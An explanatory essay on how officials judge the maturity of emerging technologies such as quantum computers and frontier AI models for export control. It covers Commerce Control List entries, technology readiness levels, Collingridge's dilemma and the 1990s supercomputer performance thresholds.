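# Judging how mature a technology is before it is deployed, for export control and security

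## How export controls work and what "mature" can mean

An export control requires a licence before an item, software or technical knowledge can leave a country or reach certain people. Many controls apply to dual-use goods such as machine tools, lasers and computers, which have both civilian and military uses. A law can list tanks or torpedoes by name, but almost every computer is harmless to sell, so officials have to describe which kinds of computer need a licence.

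Officials can judge a product that has been on the market for decades by what armies and companies do with it, but a new technology has no such record. A government that wants to keep advanced quantum computers or AI models from a rival must judge how far along they are, often before anyone outside a laboratory has used them, and there is no widely accepted way to do this. American officials faced this problem with supercomputers in the 1990s and face it again with quantum computers and frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Part of the problem is that "mature" can mean at least three things.

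### From list entry to licence

The US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security oversees exports of commercial goods and some military ones. It keeps a control list of items that need a licence. According to its *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and each category has the same five groups: equipment, testing and production gear, materials, software, and technology, which here means technical know-how. Each entry starts with a code, followed by a heading, the reasons for the control, the possible exceptions, and a list of the items with their technical features. In 4A906, the code for quantum computers, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment.

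The same regulation gives the example of an exporter who wants to send an item worth $10,000 to Chad. The item matches an entry that the government controls for reasons of national security and anti-terrorism. The exporter checks the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for each reason, where an X means that a licence is necessary. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a licence. An exception for low-value shipments only covers those worth up to $5,000, so the exporter can't use it. Another exception might be available, and the exporter has to read its conditions before deciding whether to apply for a licence.

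The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Classification* notes that most American commercial exports need no licence, and that whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Goods under the agency's authority that match no entry on the list fall into a catch-all class called EAR99.

The exporter, not the government, usually determines whether a product is on the control list. A company can ask the manufacturer for the code, request an official ruling, or classify the product on its own, which takes a technical understanding of it. List entries therefore have to be clear. If the list covered "advanced quantum computers", a sales manager could not tell whether a given machine was on it, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that the manager should have known. States that draw up lists together include a clear and objective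 specification among their criteria for an entry for this reason.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced entry 4A906, which relies on measurements instead of an adjective such as "mature". Its lowest band covers machines with at least 34 but fewer than 100 physical qubits, the hardware units of quantum information, if a basic two-qubit operation has an error rate of at most one in 10,000. With these control thresholds, an engineer can tell from test data that the band does not cover a 40-qubit machine with an error rate of one in 2,000, but would cover it if the rate fell to one in 10,000. Notes to the entry define when a qubit is "working", "connected" and "fully controlled", so two honest engineers should arrive at the same count.

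Much of the difficulty in defining controlled items is that a threshold exporters can easily check may not match the point at which a technology becomes a security concern. In *Moving beyond "dual use"*, Walker-Munro (2025) argues that existing quantum controls use arbitrary or ill-suited metrics. He adds that because so much of the field is still experimental, it is nearly impossible to tell exaggeration from verifiable science in claims about its security uses.

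An exporter whose product crosses a threshold must apply for a licence, which officials may grant or refuse. For the quantum entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for every destination, with an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Officials start from a presumption of approval for a group of close partners and a presumption of denial for countries of security concern, including China. They judge applications for other countries case by case, and consider whether the sale could add to the military potential of a country of security concern.

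### Knowledge as an export

Technology can also leave a country as knowledge that a person carries. The legal definition of an export in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* therefore includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. *Deemed Export*, guidance from Stanford's SLAC laboratory, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training among the possible releases. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information.

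The deemed export rule has wide gaps, most of them deliberate. It exempts permanent residents of the United States and, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains, fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The research exemption covers much of the work on a young technology, because universities do much of that work and companies publish a good deal of theirs.

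Quantum computing shows how awkward the choice can be. The machines are tightly controlled, but the American government mostly just monitors who has the knowledge to build them. In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added quantum know-how to the control list and also issued a general licence, a standing permission that lets American employers share it with staff from the countries of concern. More than half of American degrees in the field go to temporary residents, and the agency judged that requiring individual licences would be "devastating" to further progress. Employers must instead report each year on who has access and tell the agency within 30 days when one of these employees leaves.

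### Three meanings of maturity

Engineers usually use "maturity" to mean engineering readiness, or how far a technology has come from a principle to a working system. They often score it on the nine-step scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from observing basic principles to proving a system in operation.

Investors and industrial planners are more likely to call a technology mature when it is widely bought and used. A power plant design that runs well but has no customers would not be mature in this sense. The Department of Energy (2023) argued that readiness levels alone are "not enough" for managing a technology's path to market, and created a second scale to use alongside them. Its *Adoption Readiness Levels* turns 17 risks, including weak demand, supply chain trouble, regulation and a shortage of workers, into a score from 1 to 9.

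Third, security officials ask whether the technology already has the capability they fear (the capability of concern). There is no general scale for this because the capability differs from one technology to the next.

The answers can diverge widely. Suppose a university group builds an instrument that reads the secret key from a common type of electronic door pass from several metres away. It fills a table, takes a trained physicist a morning to align, and has never worked outside one room. No company sells it and nobody has asked for a price. It might get a four on the readiness scale, for something that functions in a laboratory, and it would score at the very bottom on adoption. Yet it already copies the passes, and a foreign intelligence service may need only one clumsy copy of the instrument and a physicist to run it. By contrast, a robot vacuum cleaner is reliable and sells in the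 millions, but gives a defence ministry little reason to worry.

The capability of concern helps determine whether there is any reason to control an item. Engineering readiness gives a rough idea of how soon a feared use might become practical, and adoption shows how much trade a control would disrupt and how many units are already beyond its reach. Officials make mistakes when they use a measurement of one kind of maturity as if it measured another, for example when they take the absence of a market as evidence that a device is harmless.

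### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes his argument that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but too little is known then about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but a great many other things depend on the car.

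Critics doubt that the dilemma is strict enough to make every attempt at control hopeless, as a literal reading implies. Croy argues that foresight comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could not predict everything about the electric car but could predict far more than people in 1908 could about the car. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. For example, a new factory process may emit well-known pollutants, and regulators need not wait to learn their effects. Parson considers prediction harder when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond to it, or when the technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined.

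The main fear about quantum computers is quite specific. A sufficiently powerful one could break encryption in wide use today, as Huber (2024) points out in *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here*. Officials don't know when that might happen or how to tell which machines bring it closer. A general-purpose AI model looks more like Parson's difficult cases, because the same model can draft letters, write software and look for security holes, and its users keep finding uses its developers had not planned.

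A laboratory result leaves out much of what an official would want to know. It usually shows how a device performed under good conditions when its makers operated it. It gives little idea of how often the device fails over a year of use by other people, what each use costs without grant funding, who wants it, or how people misuse it. According to Parson, the effects of a technology become evident only as people build it into products, scale it up and adjust their behaviour around it. Reliability and cost matter especially for the capability of concern, because an attack that works once in a thousand attempts, at great expense, is a different problem from one that works every time for a few dollars.

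Waiting for that evidence can defeat the control, because export controls are meant to prevent deployment abroad. Buyers can take a machine apart. Competitors in other countries also have time to offer something comparable, which officials call foreign availability, and a control then does little except reduce the exporter's sales. Knowledge is even harder to recover. Huber cites the many Chinese physicists who worked on cold atoms at the University of Heidelberg before moving to the University of Science and Technology of China, taking their laboratory equipment with them. A later rule could have kept the equipment from leaving, but it could not have undone the training.

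Official procedure also takes time. In *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, Evans estimates that up to four years can pass between identifying an emerging technology and harmonising controls internationally. Evans concludes that the United States should formally define only the narrowest band of technology that it can be sure it will have, and others will lack, for that long. This test is hard to meet in a field where research groups in several countries are at similar stages.

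Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping options open. Croy replies that in the early days nobody can estimate how hard correction will be either. In export control, though, a refusal is clearly easier to correct than an approval, since a government can grant a licence next year that it refused this year but cannot recall exported machines or knowledge. This favours acting early, but early controls also do damage. Several kinds of quantum hardware are competing, and Huber considers it wasteful to control those that will never win, with the burden falling on small start-ups that lack lawyers to handle the rules. Kop (2025), in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*, warns that premature regulation could stifle innovation or lock in an inferior technology.

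### Qubits and error rates

A qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit is always one or the other. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1 and ends the superposition. Describing the state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ weights, or about 17 billion for 34 qubits. Algorithms that use this structure can solve certain problems far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer.

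A physical qubit is a single hardware unit, such as a superconducting circuit, a trapped ion or a single atom, with no error correction. A quantum computer has to make qubits interact, and the standard operation for this is the controlled-NOT, or C-NOT, which flips one qubit if another is in state 1. The C-NOT error is how often this operation fails, and small differences in it have a large effect on long computations. If each operation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* of them in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the run of 10,000 succeeds about 37% of the time.

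Breaking encryption takes far longer runs than these, so engineers use error correction. They spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, then repeatedly check for faults and repair them. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable if the physical error rate is low enough; otherwise it only adds faults. A machine with 1,000 physical qubits might therefore provide a handful of good logical qubits or none, so the number of physical qubits alone is a poor guide to what the machine can do.

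### Training compute, model weights and capability tests

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers train a model by running it on huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting the weights step by step to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For a language model that uses all its weights at every step, a common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

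A developer can work out how much arithmetic training will use before it begins, which makes that figure convenient for a rule. But it measures what went into the model, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of arithmetic. Export controls are also hard to apply to a finished model because anyone can copy its weights like a file and send them across a border without a shipment, and nobody can recall the copies.

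Capability tests are a more direct measure of the abilities governments fear. Testers give a model tasks such as breaking into a mock computer network and count how often it succeeds. They can only test a model that already exists, and the result depends on the tools, time and number of attempts they allow. Success shows that the model can do the task, but failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out its full ability.

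## Technology readiness levels as a measure of maturity

Engineering readiness has the most widely used scale of the three meanings of maturity. Stan Sadin, a researcher at the American space agency NASA, conceived the first version in 1974. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, it had seven levels, which the agency did not formally define until 1989. NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper (Mankins, 1995), described the scale as a way to assess how mature a technology is and to compare different kinds of technology consistently. For example, a mission planner could use it to judge whether a new antenna or a new battery was further from being ready for flight.

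The scale spread to defence procurement after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 1999 that weapons programmes ran greater risks when they relied on immature technology. The Department of Defense formally endorsed the levels in 2001, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). A federal statute now bars a major weapons programme from entering full development until an official certifies that its technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment", which is close to the wording of level 6. The European Commission adopted the scale for Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Many of the programme's funding calls specified the level a project should reach, so applicants had to rate their own work.

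### The nine levels

The table paraphrases the Department of Defense's definitions for hardware. A "relevant environment" reproduces the most important and most stressful conditions of the intended use, for example on a vibration table. An "operational environment" is the real setting, such as an aircraft in flight.

| Level | What the technology has reached | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed and reported the basic principles | Published research on the principles |
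| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical application, which is still speculative | Papers that outline and analyse the application |
| 3 | Experiments support the critical function (proof of concept) | Laboratory measurements of separate parts, compared with predictions |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a laboratory | Tests of a makeshift assembly, with an estimate of how it differs from the final system |
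| 5 | Components work together in a relevant environment | Tests with realistic supporting parts under simulated conditions |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype near the planned performance, weight and volume |
| 7 | A prototype of the planned system works in an operational environment | Tests in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Tests of the final configuration across the expected range of conditions |
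| 9 | The finished system has succeeded in real missions | Reports from operational testing and use |

The definitions for software are similar, but the evidence differs. An algorithm running on a substitute processor in a laboratory could support level 3. For level 9, assessors would look at how the developers have dealt with defects in the deployed product.

### How an assessment works

Suppose a navy wants a sensor that tracks a submarine's movements using cold atoms, so that the crew can navigate without GPS. Assessors would begin by breaking the sensor into parts and picking out the critical technologies. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines these as technologies that are new, or new in this use, and that the system needs to meet its performance requirements on budget and on time. The guide has two lists of questions for finding them. The first covers technical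 matters, such as whether the technology has to perform beyond its original design. The second covers whether a poor understanding of the technology could affect cost, schedule or performance. A technology is a candidate if the answer to at least one question in each list is yes. The apparatus that traps the atoms would be a candidate, but the screen that displays the submarine's position would not.

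GAO recommends that a team of three to five experts assign the rating, and that they come from outside the programme if it will inform a major decision. They agree with the programme manager on what evidence would be enough, then read test reports and interview the people who ran the tests. If the atom trap has only worked with its laser and electronics on a steady laboratory bench, it is at level 4. It would have to cope with realistic vibration, tilt and temperature changes to reach level 5, and a complete prototype would have to do the same to reach level 6. A successful trial on a submarine could bring it to level 7. The Department of Defense wants test data that cover the full range of intended uses, extended if necessary by accepted methods of analysis, and does not accept a few demonstrations under favourable conditions.

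When assessors rate several technologies as a group, the group gets the level of its least mature technology. A group with four technologies at level 8 and one at level 3 is rated at level 3, even though the average is 7, because the system will not work until the least mature technology does.

The result therefore depends heavily on which technologies the assessors consider critical. In 2015 the US Navy assessed its Columbia-class submarines, a $126 billion programme of 12 boats. GAO later found that the Navy had left several technologies off the critical list and so understated the technical risk. The Army made a similar mistake with the Crusader, a mobile artillery system, partly because it had long experience with some of the technologies and took them for granted.

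Even with the right list, assigning a level takes judgement. The Department of Defense concedes that the definitions "often fail to account for all situations", and that the environment is perhaps the hardest part to interpret. When a technology does not fit the wording of a definition, the evaluator has to decide whether what it has achieved is equivalent to what the definition describes.

### Evidence on prediction and agreement

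GAO's best-known evidence for the scale is a comparison of four products. The Comanche helicopter began development with five important technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-tank munition that found its targets by sound and heat started with technologies at levels 2 and 3. Its cost grew by 88% and its schedule by 62%. A Hughes satellite with a new solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with cruise and voice controls at level 8 had no cost growth or delay.

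The sample is only four products, and they differ in more than readiness. The two that ran into trouble were complicated weapons with five new technologies each, while the other two were commercial products with one or two. GAO also notes that changes in scope, funding and pace harmed the Comanche. However, the Army's Future Combat Systems, a network of 14 weapon systems, was a larger failure that fits the same pattern. In 2008, after five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature, and the programme was cancelled in 2011. Based on these cases, a low level is a reasonable warning that a project will overrun, but they don't test whether anyone can use a level to forecast the year a technology will work.

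There is less evidence that different assessors would give the same technology the same level. In *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, Townes (2025) argues that ratings on NASA's scale probably vary with the assessor and that nobody has thoroughly validated the scale. Townes rewrote the definitions in more general terms and tested in a pilot study whether raters agreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings. The new scale was promising but needed improvement, so the pilot mainly shows that researchers can test a readiness scale like any other measuring instrument.

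NASA has had trouble with consistency too. One reason NASA (2023) gives for carrying out readiness assessments is GAO's criticism that the agency was too subjective in identifying and assessing critical technologies. An agency-wide study in 2014, four decades after Sadin's first version of the levels, produced what NASA called a wealth of new guidance and clarifications on how to interpret them.

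### Quantum technologies

Published ratings of quantum technology show how much a single number can leave out. *Quantum Technologies, Global Supply Chain, and International Peace and Security* (Cho, 2025) puts quantum sensing, "e.g., magnetometers" (which measure magnetic fields), at level 9. It puts quantum key distribution, which uses quantum states to share secret encryption keys, at level 7 and universal quantum computing at level 3. Cho took these ratings from the OECD's *A quantum technologies policy primer* (2025), which took them from 2024 work by Purohit and colleagues.

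The OECD's descriptions fit all three numbers, but the 9 applies to only some quantum sensing. The primer describes some sensing applications, such as magnetometers, as fully proven and commercial. It says that quantum radar and inertial navigation, which tracks movement without outside signals, have worked only in specific laboratory conditions, which corresponds to about level 4. Quantum key distribution has working prototypes in real-world settings, as level 7 requires. Quantum annealers, which are computers that can handle only a narrow set of optimisation problems, are being demonstrated in relevant environments, or about level 6. Universal quantum computers, which can run any quantum algorithm, have only early experimental proof.

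The distinction matters for security because several sensors with obvious military uses are among the less mature ones. Inertial sensors could guide vehicles underwater or underground, where GPS doesn't reach, and quantum radar might detect stealth aircraft. An official who read that quantum sensing was at level 9 might conclude that it was too late to control any of it. Even one type of device can span several levels. GPS has long used caesium atomic clocks, but the more precise optical clocks are still advanced prototypes.

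The rating for universal quantum computers depends on their intended use. At the time of the primer, IBM had a chip with 1,121 physical qubits, and customers could already run small programs on quantum computers over the internet. Such a service is well above level 3 if the intended use is research on small quantum programs. The OECD's low rating makes sense if the intended use is useful work that ordinary computers cannot do, because the OECD judged that no quantum computer could yet do such work.

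Kristel Michielsen and Thomas Lippert, of the Jülich research centre in Germany, drew up a separate nine-level scale for quantum computers. Its level 3 is the manufacture of imperfect physical qubits, level 5 is a small processor without error correction, and level 6 is a small processor with error correction. At level 9, quantum computers exceed the power of classical ones. A processor with hundreds of uncorrected qubits would be at about level 5 on this scale, but it belongs to a technology that the OECD rates at level 3 in its table. A reader who didn't know the scales were different could mistake the gap for two levels of progress.

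Both scales also reduce a great deal of information to one number. Fedorov, Gisin and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold*, attribute the "lack of universal metrics" partly to the variety of hardware and computing models. They recommend considering both technical benchmarks, such as the number of operations a machine can perform in sequence, and what matters to users, such as cost, speed and the range of problems it can solve.

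### Artificial intelligence

Researchers tried to adapt the levels to AI before today's general-purpose models came into wide use. In *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo rated technologies such as machine translation, self-driving cars and virtual assistants. They plotted each technology's readiness against its generality, because broader versions of a technology generally had lower readiness levels. For example, a car that drives itself along a fixed route was much closer to routine use than one that can go anywhere.

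In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022), Lavin and colleagues took a more practical approach, setting out a development process with levels from 0 to 9 and a review before each step up. Teams could also send a system back to an earlier level, for instance if its training data proved unsuitable. Both works are now mainly of historical interest for rating frontier models. The process was designed for teams building a system for a known purpose, and the trade-off between breadth and readiness has weakened now that very broad models are in everyday use.

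A popular chat assistant broadly fits the Department of Defense's description of level 9 software, since it runs reliably in real use and its developers maintain it. But that level applies only to the assistant, when used for the jobs its developers intended. GAO advises assessors to re-evaluate a technology whenever its planned use or environment changes, because a technology that is mature in one setting may be less mature in another. A general-purpose model has no complete list of planned uses, so it can't be assigned a single readiness level.

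Suppose a company releases a model for summarising contracts. A few weeks later, a user connects the model to a network scanner, and it breaks into a practice server in 3 of 20 attempts. The model is at readiness level 9 as a summariser but might be at level 4 as a hacking tool. The user then spends a weekend writing better instructions, and the model succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts. Its hacking ability, which would worry a security official, has improved considerably although the company has not changed the model. Nobody would have assessed the model for hacking before release because nobody had thought of that use.

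New hardware usually has to go through workshops and test ranges as it moves up the scale. NASA says that moving from level 1 to level 9 often takes years, which gives officials time to assess the technology a second time. But someone with access to a finished AI model can go from an idea to real use in days, and officials may find out only after the use has caused harm.

### The scale as a tool for export control

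US officials who review technologies for possible export control have used readiness levels as one piece of evidence. The scale is a natural choice because it already exists and defence agencies know it. But its designers meant it to help an organisation manage its own projects, and several features that suit that purpose work poorly for export control.

The scale is ordinal, so it ranks stages, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Moving from level 3 to 4 may be much easier or much harder than moving from 6 to 7, and the levels do not indicate how long the next step will take. NASA's chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which a NASA manager considered "almost meteoric". Richard Feynman proposed quantum computing in 1981, and in 2025 the OECD still described universal quantum computers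 in terms that match level 3. An official who knows that a rival's technology is at level 3 cannot tell from that alone whether a control would come decades early or only just in time. Engineers have devised separate measures to help judge future progress, including a five-step scale of how difficult further development will be.

An assessment also rates a technology for one intended use, by the standards of the organisation that will use it. If the US Navy wants the cold-atom sensor for long patrols, it needs the sensor to work in every sea and at every temperature. A foreign navy might settle for a version that works for six hours in calm water. The sensor could be useful abroad while still rated level 5 in the United States. The exporter and the licensing officer may not know how the buyer plans to use it, and the buyer has good reason to hide a military use.

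A readiness level also does not measure performance or harm. A pocket calculator and the fastest supercomputer in regular service are both at level 9, so a control list entry for computers needs a measure of what the machine can do. At most, officials could also consider readiness when setting the threshold for that measure.

The people who supply the evidence also have different incentives in export control than in procurement. GAO found that many procurement programmes ran over budget because of overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology, and it values independent assessors partly for that reason. A company that wants to avoid export licences would have a motive to rate its product as less ready than it is, though it might describe the same product to investors as much more mature. An independent team could correct for this if it had the test data, but it would rarely have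 such data for a foreign competitor, whose progress officials need to know when they judge foreign availability.

Defenders of the scale can accept much of this and reply that a rough common measure is better than none. GAO argues that the levels give scientists, engineers and budget officials a common language, and that an assessment can protect a manager from pressure to accept immature technology. It also acknowledges that some agencies have questioned the value of these assessments, and that there is no widely accepted process for judging maturity. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, keeps the technology levels in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) but adds four other scales, covering manufacturing, how committed buyers are, whether a funded requirement exists, and whether troops are willing and able to adopt the product.

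The defenders' reply is convincing for procurement, where the buyer sets the requirements, can demand the test data and can pay for more tests if the results are unclear. In export control, it supports a smaller role for the scale. Readiness levels can help officials separate commercial magnetometers from experimental quantum radar, and prompt them to reassess a cold-atom navigation sensor when the first prototype goes to sea. Officials writing the control list entry would still have to decide how accurate a sensor must be before it needs a licence.

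## Supercomputer thresholds and the Militarily Critical Technologies List

American officials had to choose such a number for computers in the 1990s. Defence laboratories used the fastest machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines. But companies and universities also wanted powerful computers, and American manufacturers wanted to sell them abroad. At first the government controlled supercomputers by name. In 1984 it agreed with Japan to coordinate exports of the ten or so most powerful models (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). The two governments did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the governments replaced the names with a performance threshold.

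### Composite theoretical performance

The threshold used a measure called composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). An exporter took the rate at which each arithmetic unit could deliver results and multiplied it by 1/3 + *w*/96, where *w* was the length of the numbers in bits. A unit that delivered 300 million results per second scored 300 Mtops with 64-bit numbers, but only 200 Mtops with 32-bit numbers. The exporter then added up the units' scores, with an allowance for losses when the units had to share data.

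An exporter could apply the formula using only the computer's hardware specifications. The states that adopted it chose not to time real programs, because the results would have depended on the software. This made the measure easy to check, like the qubit numbers and training compute used in more recent controls, but it left out much of what makes a computer useful. When NASA tried a set of test programs on its workstations, slightly more than half of the programs were too big to run on any of them, whatever the machines' theoretical speed. An Intel supercomputer that processed radar images could sustain only 40–50% of its peak rate.

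The table shows how the threshold rose. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the later increases in a report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers of increasing concern, and the table's figures from that year on are for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date of agreement, rule or announcement | Threshold (Mtops) | Scope |
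|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Revised definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
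| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

Officials raised the threshold seven times in under eleven years, to almost 1,000 times its original value. On average it doubled about every 13 months, but the increases were uneven. The 1996 figure stayed in place for three and a half years, and then officials raised it four times within 18 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, so many would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rule.

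### A lower and an upper bound

The 1996 threshold came from a study that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart did in about three months for the Departments of Commerce and Defense. They wanted a method of setting thresholds that others could repeat and challenge. They began with three conditions for a control to make sense: some important military problems must require a powerful computer, some countries of concern must be able to use one, and governments must be able to keep such computers from those countries. The first and third conditions each limit the threshold.

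The third condition sets the lower bound at the performance of the best computer that governments can no longer track. A supercomputer that cost more than $10 million was easy to trace because the manufacturer sold only a few dozen and sent its own engineers to install and service them. But Goodman and colleagues judged that nobody could control the larger workstations from Silicon Graphics. Dealers and other middlemen had sold thousands of them. In 1994 a two-processor version cost $128,000, and the buyer could later expand it to as many as 18 processors without telling the company.

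The study treated a model as uncontrollable only two years after it first shipped, to allow time for sales to build up and a second-hand market to develop. It also looked at what Russia, China and India could build themselves, since no American rule could take that away. By 1995 their machines were generally weaker than the Western workstations, so the workstations set the lower bound. It was about 4,200 Mtops in 1995, and the study projected 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997.

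To find the upper bound, the researchers reviewed about 700 computer applications at the Department of Defense. Where they had time for interviews, they asked engineers for the smallest computer that could run the application, and looked up its score. They excluded every application that needed less than the lower bound, because foreign militaries could already get a computer for it. The upper bound was the computing power needed for the least demanding important application that remained. In 1995 this was about 7,000 Mtops, the level needed for a group of applications that included developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another group, including military weather forecasting and unmanned aircraft, began at about 10,000 Mtops.

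A sensible threshold *T* satisfies *L* ≤ *T* < *U*, where *L* is the lower bound and *U* is the upper bound. With the 1995 figures, that means at least 4,200 and less than 7,000 Mtops. A threshold of 6,000 would have let companies sell the workstations freely while still requiring a licence for a computer that could process the radar images. Within the range, the choice was a matter of policy. A cautious government could choose a number near 4,200 to control everything it was able to, while one that cared more about trade could go almost to 7,000 without giving up control over many more military uses.

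In 1997 the bounds would cross, because the threshold would have to be both at least 7,600 and less than 7,000. If officials had kept it at 6,000, American companies would have needed licences for computers that dealers were selling around the world, and a foreign navy could still have bought a second-hand workstation and added processors. Raising the threshold to 7,600 would have meant openly giving up on controlling computers for the sensors and radar images. The navy would have got its computer either way, but keeping the threshold at 6,000 would also have lost exporters sales and taken up licensing officers' time.

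The next step in the method is to drop the lost uses from the list and look for the next group. The weather forecasts and unmanned aircraft at 10,000 Mtops would again give a valid range, from 7,600 to 10,000. However, the study projected that the lower bound would pass 16,000 Mtops before the end of the decade, which would overtake most of this group as well. If no important use remains above the lower bound, there is no reason to have a threshold unless someone invents a more demanding use.

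By 1995, export controls could no longer prevent many uses of supercomputers, including some that the government still gave as reasons for the controls. The study found that export controls on computers could not stop a country from designing a first nuclear weapon, and that networks of ordinary workstations could do significant codebreaking. The F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, was designed on a Cray supercomputer of 958 Mtops, less than a quarter of the lower bound.

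Both bounds involved judgement. If workstations became uncontrollable after one year instead of two, the lower bound would rise sooner. The upper bound depended on engineers' estimates of the smallest computer they could manage with, which were hard to give because they were used to asking for bigger ones. Their answers reflected American methods, and scientists with poorer equipment might have found methods that needed less computing. Because the study stated its assumptions, a critic could change one of them and work out a new range. The researchers recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year, since they did not trust detailed projections much beyond that.

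According to Georgia Tech's page on *Building on the Basics*, the study became much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. The government followed the study's numbers more closely than its advice. It set the new threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000 Mtops, the top of the valid range. The study projected that this threshold would be out of date in 1997, but officials did not raise it until July 1999.

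### Clusters of cheap computers

The government based the increases almost entirely on the lower bound. In August 2000 it raised the threshold to 28,000 Mtops, and in a Federal Register notice (2000) it justified a matching change by the "widespread commercial availability" of computers up to that level. The new threshold was slightly above the score of an eight-processor machine that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001.

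A statute also required the president to tell Congress about every potential military use of computers up to the new threshold, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August report covered only 22 of 172 known uses, although the officials who wrote it took their information from a study that listed all 172. The report also did not explain what would happen if Russia or China obtained computers for any of the 22. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", so even the lower bound had no agreed meaning.

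GAO objected mainly that the system controlled single machines while engineers were learning to link many cheap ones into clusters. Clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the new threshold. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built one, and officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that people in China and India knew how to build them. GAO concluded that the controls could not keep powerful computing from countries of concern.

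The comparison between 70,000 and 28,000 is less decisive than it looks, because a cluster cannot do everything that a single machine with the same score can. The computers in a cluster exchange data slowly, which hardly matters if each can work on its own part of a problem but matters a great deal in a weather forecast, where every patch of air affects its neighbours. Goodman and colleagues cite a test in which workstations on an office network took four times as long to produce a forecast as one processor of a Cray supercomputer, and using more than eight workstations added little speed. Networks had improved by 2000, but the Los Alamos officials still thought that clusters were harder to run than to build. The controls may therefore have continued to hinder some uses, but officials could not tell which ones because they had a single score for every purpose.

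GAO also reported that government experts and manufacturers agreed the score was outdated even for single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Specialists who met in 1997 had found that a computer's real performance could differ from its score by a factor of two.

### The search for another measure

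GAO collected a dozen ideas for improving the controls, and most had an obvious weakness. Officials could count processors, but the industry did not agree on what a processor was. They could time a standard program, but the result would change with the operating system, and designers could build computers to do well or badly on it. Another proposal was to rate a computer by what its buyer could upgrade it to, so one with four processor slots would count as a four-processor machine even if it shipped with one. This would have closed the gap the Silicon Graphics workstations exposed, but buyers could still have linked several computers.

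Some experts suggested tying the threshold to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful computers. For instance, a licence might be required only for a machine fast enough to enter the list. The threshold would then have risen automatically as the market advanced, without waiting for a president to act. But a computer's position on the list does not show what a military could do with it. A government official made the same objection to a proposal to tie the threshold to sales.

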